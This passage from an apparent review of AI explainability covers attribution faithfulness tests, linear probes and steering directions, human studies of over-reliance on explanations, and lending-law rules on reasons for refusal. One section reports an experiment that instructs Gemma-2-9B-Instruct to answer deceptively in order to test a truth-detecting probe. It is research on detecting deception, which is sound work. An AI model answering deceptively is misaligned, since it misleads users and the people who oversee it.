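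They applied this to 16 datasets and nine ways of scoring words. Methods that hide words and measure how the output changes were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients, presumably in part because the gaps no longer disrupted the network's predictions. The test takes little compute and can be run on the classifier people will use, provided its developers trained it to accept gaps. An auditor who fine-tunes someone else's classifier to accept them ends up testing a different classifier, as with ROAR.

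*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The model was trained to fill in hidden words in text totaling more than a trillion words and word fragments, so hiding a word removes its information without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The developers consider an explanation faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes, much as in the infidelity test, and the changes are of a kind the model saw in training.

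Steerling-8B meets the second condition when someone hides whole words. But its scores for input words come from integrated gradients, with a hidden word as the baseline. This method evaluates the model on numerical blends of a word and a gap, whereas it was trained only on whole words and whole gaps. The developers therefore go too far when they describe the entire path from gap to word as familiar to the model. Their four measures of interpretability all concern the model's internal concepts, so they do not test the word scores. An easy check would be to hide one word at a time and compare the change in output with that word's score.

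Training a model this way does not seem to make it much less capable. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### What a probe's weights describe

Researchers can also change a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often start by training a linear probe to predict some property from this activity, such as the birth year of a person named in the text.

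A probe is a separate model from the network. Its weights show exactly what the probe's output depends on, just as the bank's weights do for the loan score. But even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the same activity to produce its own answers, because a network can carry information that it never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers treat the probe's weights as a direction, shift the network's activity along it, and check whether the network's answer changes as expected.

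Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found that a probe's score and a model's next word can depend on different internal features. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, they traced which features raised a probe's score for a concept and which raised the probability of the next word, then switched off the features that mattered for only one of the two. In Gemma, switching off the features that mattered only for a toxicity probe cut its score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next word. Switching off those that mattered only for the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the concept, and hardly affected the probes.

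The second result is unsurprising, since the researchers picked those features for supporting the word. The first is more informative, but it covers only the next word, and recognising toxicity might affect what the model writes later. The separation was also less clear for a truthfulness probe. In Gemma, switching off the features that mattered only for that probe changed the next word in 25% of cases.

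### Why plain probes favour quiet directions

The way researchers fit a probe can determine whether shifting activity along its weights has any effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why with a formula. They describe a network's activity by its principal components, which are directions along which the activity varies without correlation between them. Because the directions are uncorrelated, each one's weight can be worked out separately:

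weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty / n)

The target is the property that the probe should read, n is the number of examples, and the penalty is how strongly ridge regression penalizes large weights. Plain least squares has a penalty of zero, so it divides the covariance by the variance alone. If the activity hardly varies along a direction, even a tiny covariance produces a large weight.

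Take 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. One direction is loud and related to the target, and the other is quiet and unrelated to it. In a sample of this size, the quiet direction will typically still have a covariance of about 0.00011 by chance:

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
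| Loud, related | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the unrelated direction has more than four times the weight of the related one. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the activity varies so little along the unrelated direction. The standardised weights would be in the right order, at 0.5 for the related direction and 0.011 for the unrelated one. So this is partly the old problem of comparing raw weights for features on different scales.

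This becomes a serious problem when researchers use the raw weights as the direction for a shift, because most of the shift then goes into the quiet direction. Replacing the activity's value along the probe's direction with the value from another input would carry over only about 5% of the difference along the loud direction with the plain probe in the table, but nearly all of it with the ridge probe. A real network can have thousands of directions, many of them quiet, so a plain probe may do even worse.

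### The birth-year experiment

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born in the 20th century, each ending in "was born in 19". Their probes read the birth year from 4,096 numbers in one of the model's layers. The researchers then took the activity for one person, replaced its value along the probe's direction with another person's, and compared the decade that the model now predicted with the other person's real decade. The intervention loss is the average squared error, in decades:

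| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction fitted to interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The plain probe predicted the birth year best, but intervening along its direction gave the same loss as not intervening. The method in the last row searches for the direction that changes the model's answers most accurately, regardless of how well the birth year can be read from it. The ridge probe's direction was 26 degrees away from that one, and the plain probe's was 85 degrees away.

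A loss of 7.1 is still a modest success. A swap that moved every prediction about 28% of the way towards the other person's decade would produce this loss. If the model's original predictions were accurate, an edit that made it predict the average decade for everybody would do about as well.

The ridge probe's figures are also somewhat too favorable, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss and had no separate test data for this comparison. But they chose from only about a dozen probes, each fitted only to read the birth year, so the choice alone is unlikely to explain why one came so close to the direction fitted to interventions.

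Their evidence from a small artificial network is stronger. The network predicted sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the researchers could calculate the correct output after any intervention. The intervention loss was 0.214 for the plain probe, 0.00195 for the ridge probe and 0.00188 for the direction fitted to interventions. A single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the plain probe's squared weight.

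The usual test on new data would not have exposed the problem in the artificial network, because the plain probe was also more accurate than the ridge probe on unseen sequences. In Llama, the test would have raised suspicion, because the plain probe's error rose to 0.38 on new prompts, versus 0.28 for the ridge probe.

### From weights to the pattern

When the penalty is very large, the variance has little effect in the formula, and the weights become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target. For a least-squares probe, this is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend using instead of the weights. As the ridge penalty grows, the probe's direction therefore shifts gradually from its unpenalized weights towards its pattern.

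The best direction in Llama was somewhere in between, since the intervention loss rose again when the penalty became too large. Emneby and colleagues note that a loud direction unrelated to the target should get no weight under a very large penalty. In a sample, however, it will have some covariance with the target by chance, and louder directions will typically have more. The loudest direction in Llama had a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples, its covariance with the target would typically be about 1.8 by chance alone, more than the genuine covariance of 1 in the example above. So a plain probe can put too much weight on quiet noise and a pattern too much on loud noise, which may be why a moderate penalty worked best.

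The results cover one language model and one artificial network. The formula applies to probes that predict a number, but most probes in practice predict a class.

### A probe for truth

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between large weights and large effects for a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers instructed this language model to answer deceptively and broke its activity into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activity as a combination of a few features at a time.

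They ranked these features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. For example, the two lists shared 12 of their top 100 features, when chance would produce less than one.

The researchers then switched features off and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Switching off features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The 27% came from switching off 54 shared features, and switching off only 16 of them flipped 13%. When the researchers chose the features using one half of their 1,600 statements and tested them on the other half, the figures for the three groups were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so shared features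 still had more effect than probe-only features, but by a much smaller margin.

Removing the probe's whole direction still flipped 18% of answers, which suggests that the model uses it. Switching off only the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output flipped 17.6%, while switching off the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped only 6%. A feature's contribution depends on how active it is as well as on how well it aligns with the probe. As with Llama's quiet directions, a large weight on something that hardly varies or is rarely active can have little effect.

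The flips also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Tiwari and colleagues also considered a logistic regression probe but rejected it because its most important features depended on the penalty. Its accuracy on the training data was at least 98% at every penalty, yet the most heavily penalised version shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. Anyone who lists the features such a probe relies on should therefore also report the penalty. The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so other settings might give quite different percentages.

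### Probe weights compared with SHAP

If a probe's weights can mislead, SHAP scores for the probe might be a better guide to what the network uses. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this in GPT-2 Small. They trained a logistic regression probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using a sparse autoencoder's features, and it was right 76% of the time. They then raised 116 of the features, one at a time, and measured how the network's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. These are the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

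| Score | Direction of the effect | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | −0.05 | 0.26 |

The probe's weights were better than SHAP at indicating whether a feature pushed the network towards "wonderful" or "awful", but SHAP was somewhat better at indicating how strongly.

SHAP's failure on direction probably comes more from averaging the scores than from SHAP itself. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score depends on how far the feature is from its average, which Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated from 100 reviews. They then averaged the signed scores over 2,000 other reviews. Scores for values above and below the 100-review average largely cancel, so the sign of the result depends mostly on chance differences between the two samples. SHAP scores for individual reviews avoid this cancellation. In a test on 100 reviews that counted only active features,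 their average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

Another problem is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2. The scores could be exactly right about the probe and still be a poor guide to GPT-2.

Explanation methods can agree with each other without accurately predicting measured effects. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of them predicted the direction of the effects.

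All these correlations are uncertain. The linear probe's 0.41 for direction and SHAP's 0.26 for size remained significant after a correction for multiple testing when the researchers used all 116 features. When they repeated the analysis on random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after the correction. The study also covers only one small network, one layer and one pair of words.

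Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activity had changed than to randomly chosen ones 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight to detect.

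## Experiments with people who read explanations

An explanation can be correct about what a classifier's output depends on and still not help the reader judge whether the output is right. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, show them a model's advice with or without an explanation, and count their mistakes. A useful explanation would lead people to follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

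### Trust and warranted trust

People over-rely on a model when they accept wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Suppose a classifier answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. These invented figures show how two explanations might change what its users do:

| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Agree with the model overall | Final accuracy |
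|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 40% | 84% | 88% |

The persuasive explanation raises trust the most but leaves accuracy unchanged. Trust is warranted only if the model is reliable in the case at hand, so an explanation that produces warranted trust must make people more doubtful when the model is wrong.

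The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 118 people who were not medical experts rated three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ratings like these cannot show whether people trust the right predictions. The students who lost trust in the husky and wolf classifier were right to do so, but nobody tested whether they would have kept trusting a good classifier.

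### What happens when people see the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of visible weights. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Its weights worked like those of the bank's loan model, although it predicted a number rather than a class.

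Each participant saw a model that used either two features or eight, with either its weights shown or only its predictions. The two models were about equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones. For each apartment, those who had a model guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions much better than the other groups did. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations.

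However, they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following it would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants. Their reported confidence in the model was 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

The weights also made people worse at catching a mistake. One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this high price less than people who did not. The gaps below, in standard deviations, are calculated from the published test statistics:

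| Experiment | People compared | Gap in correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: people estimated the price before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: no warning about the odd layout | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: with a warning | 403 | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout. The effect of the warning supports this, but it also fits another explanation. The weights may have made the high price look justified by showing where the extra 700,000 dollars came from, until the warning gave people a reason to doubt it.

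Either way, the explanation was not at fault. It showed the model's own weights, and the participants' better guesses show that many understood what those weights did. They could work out how the model reached its price and still not notice that the price was too high.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were the least accurate of any group with a model. One possible reason is that the total number of rooms had a negative weight, as age did in the wage model. The researchers suspect that some people took the negative weight on rooms for an error.

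The visible weights did help the researchers, who saw from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and chose the odd apartments on that basis. Someone with time to look for a model's weaknesses can therefore use its weights to find them, though people pricing one apartment after another apparently did not.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In a pilot study reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), three groups of 50 people judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative with the help of a logistic regression classifier. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while the others also saw highlights on the words that the weights made most influential. Highlighting the words that supported the prediction made people slightly more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall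 accuracy did not change significantly.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the model was about as accurate as people working alone, which meant either could be right where the other was wrong. For the reviews, a neural network made the predictions and the highlights came from LIME. About 100 people took part in each condition.

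On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's predictions and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the predicted class reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

When the model was wrong, explanations of its predicted answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by about 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see the model's mistakes on book reviews, so they learned to rely on it less.

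Highlighting only the words that support the predicted class is a poor way to warn people that the prediction may be wrong. A mixed review contains both praise and criticism, so the software can usually find words to support either answer. The researchers therefore also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the model still has to find the right answer.

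### Why earlier studies looked more favorable

Several earlier studies found that people did better with explanations. Bansal and colleagues point out that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model 74.6%. In a task like that, anything that makes people follow the model more often will probably raise their accuracy, even if they never read the explanation.

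*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

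Showing an explanation made no significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues go further than their evidence in concluding that explanations do not affect how well people and AI work together, and that researchers may wish to give them less attention. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis treated all explanations as one category, so helpful explanations in some experiments could have offset harmful ones in others. Vaccaro and colleagues also say they had too few studies to test whether the effect depended on circumstances such as the type of AI.

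### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a model that relies on the wrong features. The researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

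Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists the three biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or over, another of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third of COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

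Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from there, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The heat maps clearly did not undo all of the harm, but the results do not rule out that they undid more than half of it.

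Clinicians could have noticed the model's bias in some of the heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from the model biased by age. The map highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The bias caused by the filter was probably harder to see, because a filter can change the whole image. A heat map may show that kind of change no better than it showed the blurred backgrounds in the dog photographs.

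Other medical studies leave the value of explanations uncertain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would also have done well.

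### Misread explanations and false ones

When an explanation leads someone to a bad decision, either it described the model inaccurately or the person misread an accurate description. A more faithful method could fix only the inaccuracy. Much of the evidence so far concerns misreading, since the apartment weights described the model exactly.

People who build models misread explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six saw the curves of an additive model, like the one Caruana and colleagues used to reanalyse the pneumonia data. The other five saw SHAP scores for a model made of decision trees.

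The researchers had added common faults to the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues the researchers asked about, but they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

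In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, 5.6% could accurately say what the scores for a single prediction meant, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. The additive model's curves are the model itself, so anyone who misunderstood them misread a faithful explanation.

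About half of the participants in the survey saw false explanations, in which the plots' feature names were rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct plots, but they were about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention suspicions about it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

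Kaur and colleagues had about 50 people in each group, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, if scrambled plots hardly change the decision to deploy a model, making the plots more accurate may not change it much either. More experienced participants read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners or lay users misused such tools or trusted them too much.

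Bansal and colleagues' experiments with logic questions give clearer evidence of harm from explanations that did not describe the model. No available software could produce reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote arguments for the answers, using a test preparation book for the correct answers. The arguments were plausible but did not describe how the network had chosen its answer. When the network was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence.

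### Explanations that are cheap to check

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may accept the advice without checking it.

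In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. The estimated effect was 1.74, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 2.76. If these figures are log-odds, as they appear to be, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer about sixfold. It also made people more accurate overall. A separate study of 114 people also found less over-reliance with the path.

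Other results fit the argument about effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path but were harder to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

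Vasconcelos and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attempt to make people think harder, for example by making them wait before seeing the explanation. That also reduced over-reliance, but people accepted less of the correct advice too. The highlighted path was more useful because it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The explanation could do this because it showed a path through the maze, and a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. The path doesn't need to reflect the AI's reasoning, and the simulated AI had none. Weights and attribution scores don't offer this kind of proof. Anyone can redo the bank's sum and confirm that the model refused the applicant, but this doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

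## Reasons owed to people whom a classifier judges

In the United States and the European Union, a lender that refuses someone a loan must explain why if the applicant asks, and often even if they don't. The laws differ in what the explanation must describe, and an explanation that satisfies them may still be useless to the applicant.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

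The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and that the lender may not omit any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must also give the true reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

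The rule therefore requires a faithful reason, meaning one the score depended on, but not necessarily a plausible one. A factor can be a principal reason without affecting repayment, or even without carrying any information about repayment by itself.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. For a linear model, comparing with all applicants gives the same numbers as interventional SHAP. Take the bank's refused applicant from the start, with invented averages for the other applicants. The shortfalls are in points of the model's score:

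| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $5,000 | 0.50 | $3,000 | none |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Bonus-month payslip | yes | 10% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.36 |
| Landline | no | 50% | 0.30 | 20% | 0.12 |

Income is the main reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it is not a reason at all when the comparison is with those who just passed. The main reason is then the bonus month. That reason is faithful because the entry did lower the score, but waiting for an ordinary payslip would not help the applicant, since it would also show less income.

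### Withdrawn guidance and new warnings

In its 2022 circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. It added in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to rely on the reasons listed on its sample forms when those reasons do not fit.

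The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) cites a new policy of avoiding guidance and a reduction in the bureau's enforcement, and calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the statutes, the regulations and their official commentary did not change (NCLC, 2025). A lender that takes its reasons from SHAP scores therefore still has to make sure that those reasons accurately describe the factors its model scored, though it has less cause to expect the bureau to check.

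In July 2026, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, Michelle Bowman, said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). In November, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the Fed had warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A statement of reasons may not reveal this, because "rental history" would be a faithful reason even if the model used it mainly as a stand-in for race.

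States can add their own requirements. Colorado's SB 26-189, for example, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What European law adds

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that CK could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's data.

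Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that a company cannot refuse merely by invoking trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

US law requires accurate reasons, while the GDPR also requires an explanation that the person can understand. The bank could not meet the GDPR's standard just by sending the applicant the classifier's four weights.

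The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers lending more specifically. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a consumer assessed by automated processing can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their own view and request a review.

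Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and under the Act as adopted in 2024 it applies from 2 August 2026. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring because the directive already provides the right. That is probably correct for ordinary consumer loans but too broad for credit scoring in general, since the directive excludes some loans, such as mortgages.

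Górski also argues that people need a legal justification as well as a technical account of how the system reached its result. The distinction is useful because attribution scores cannot show whether a lender was allowed to count a factor. But a justification that the lender writes separately could be persuasive without describing the model. The imaginary refusal letter had this fault, since it cited income and a missed payment but left out the landline. An applicant needs to know the factors that the model used and the lender's grounds for using them.

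### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose another lender scores applicants on monthly income, in thousands of dollars, and on their debt ratio, the percentage of income that they spend on debt payments. Among its past borrowers these features are collinear: for every extra 1,000 dollars of income, the ratio is typically ten points lower. The lender trains its model in spring and again in autumn, on a new sample of loans:

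spring score = −2.8 + 0.8 × income − 0.02 × debt ratio

autumn score = 2.0 + 0.2 × income − 0.08 × debt ratio

The weights look very different, but the models give the same score to anyone whose debt ratio is typical for their income. Past loans give the lender little basis for choosing between the models.

An applicant earns 4,000 dollars a month and spends 1,600 of it on debts, which is a ratio of 40%. The average applicant earns 5,000 dollars and has a ratio of 30%. The lender requires a score of at least zero:

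| | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | −0.4, refused | −0.4, refused |
| Shortfall on income | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shortfall on debt ratio | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Main reason | income | debt ratio |
| Score after cutting debt payments by $400 | −0.2, refused | 0.4, approved |
| Score after a raise of $500 | 0.09, approved | 0.06, approved |

Each reason is faithful to the model that produced it. The Attribution Impossibility showed that no single fixed ranking could match both models. The lender also did not violate Regulation B, which requires the reasons for the decision it made, not for one that another model might have made.

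The applicant learns from either notice which entry to check first. If the lender still lists a debt that the applicant has paid off, the applicant can ask for a correction and a new decision. They may also learn that the lender used a factor it should not have used.

But the notice would not show how large a change they need. Cutting debt payments by 200 dollars a month would be enough under the autumn model, but the spring model would require a cut of 800. Someone given a correct reason for refusal under the autumn model might pay off enough debt to qualify under it, then be refused again because the lender has since retrained the model and now has one like the spring version.

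The notice could also steer the applicant away from a change that would get the loan approved. The autumn model gives income little weight, and raising only the income entry by 500 dollars would leave the score at −0.3. But a real raise of 500 dollars would also lower the debt ratio to about 36%, and either model would then approve the loan. To give reliable advice, the lender has to know how a change in one entry would affect the others.

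### When fixing the cited reason changes nothing

Researchers use the word recourse for a change that a person could make to get a different decision. A faithful reason may not show the person any such change if several grounds are each enough for a refusal, because removing one ground would leave the others in place.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. A language model given the rules and the application explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be ineligible because of the home.

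To find out how common this is, Arunkumar V wrote software versions of seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, 95% to 100% of refusals with at least two reasons could not be reversed by fixing only one of them. In the seventh, all the reasons involved the same fact, so changing that fact removed every reason.

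These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure what share of real applicants face this problem. They do show that the rules themselves can cause it, however well anyone explains them.

In the main experiment, 20 language models explained refusals drawn from a set of 420, half of which had more than one reason. This produced 141,750 explanations under various instructions. An explanation passed if changing only the facts it cited, in any way, could reverse the decision. With the standard instructions, these were the results for refusals with more than one reason:

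| Language models | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Five leading commercial models | 92–99% |
| Four larger open models | 44–97% |
| Eleven smaller open models | 23–70% |

When there were four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

Checking whether an explanation was correct did not show whether acting on it would reverse the refusal. For refusals with several reasons, whether the explanation cited a true one predicted this no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Among explanations that covered at least one reason completely, 37% would have left the person refused. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, also did poorly at identifying which explanations would work when asked whether the reasons were correct (AUROC 0.62), but it reached 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

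Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time. But the standard was lenient, because an explanation could pass without saying which change would work. When Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models what the person should change, and then made exactly those changes, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

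Some applicants can do nothing to reverse a refusal, and an honest explanation would make that clear. In the three benefit systems, facts that Arunkumar V treated as unchangeable, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the possible cases with several reasons for refusal.

Unlike these fixed rules, a credit score usually lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, but the problem can arise in lending too. Suppose someone with an income of 1,800 dollars, two missed payments and no landline applies to the first bank in an ordinary month. The score is −1.0 + 0.9 − 1.6 = −1.7. The missed payments could well be the main reason, but even without them the score would rise only to −0.1.

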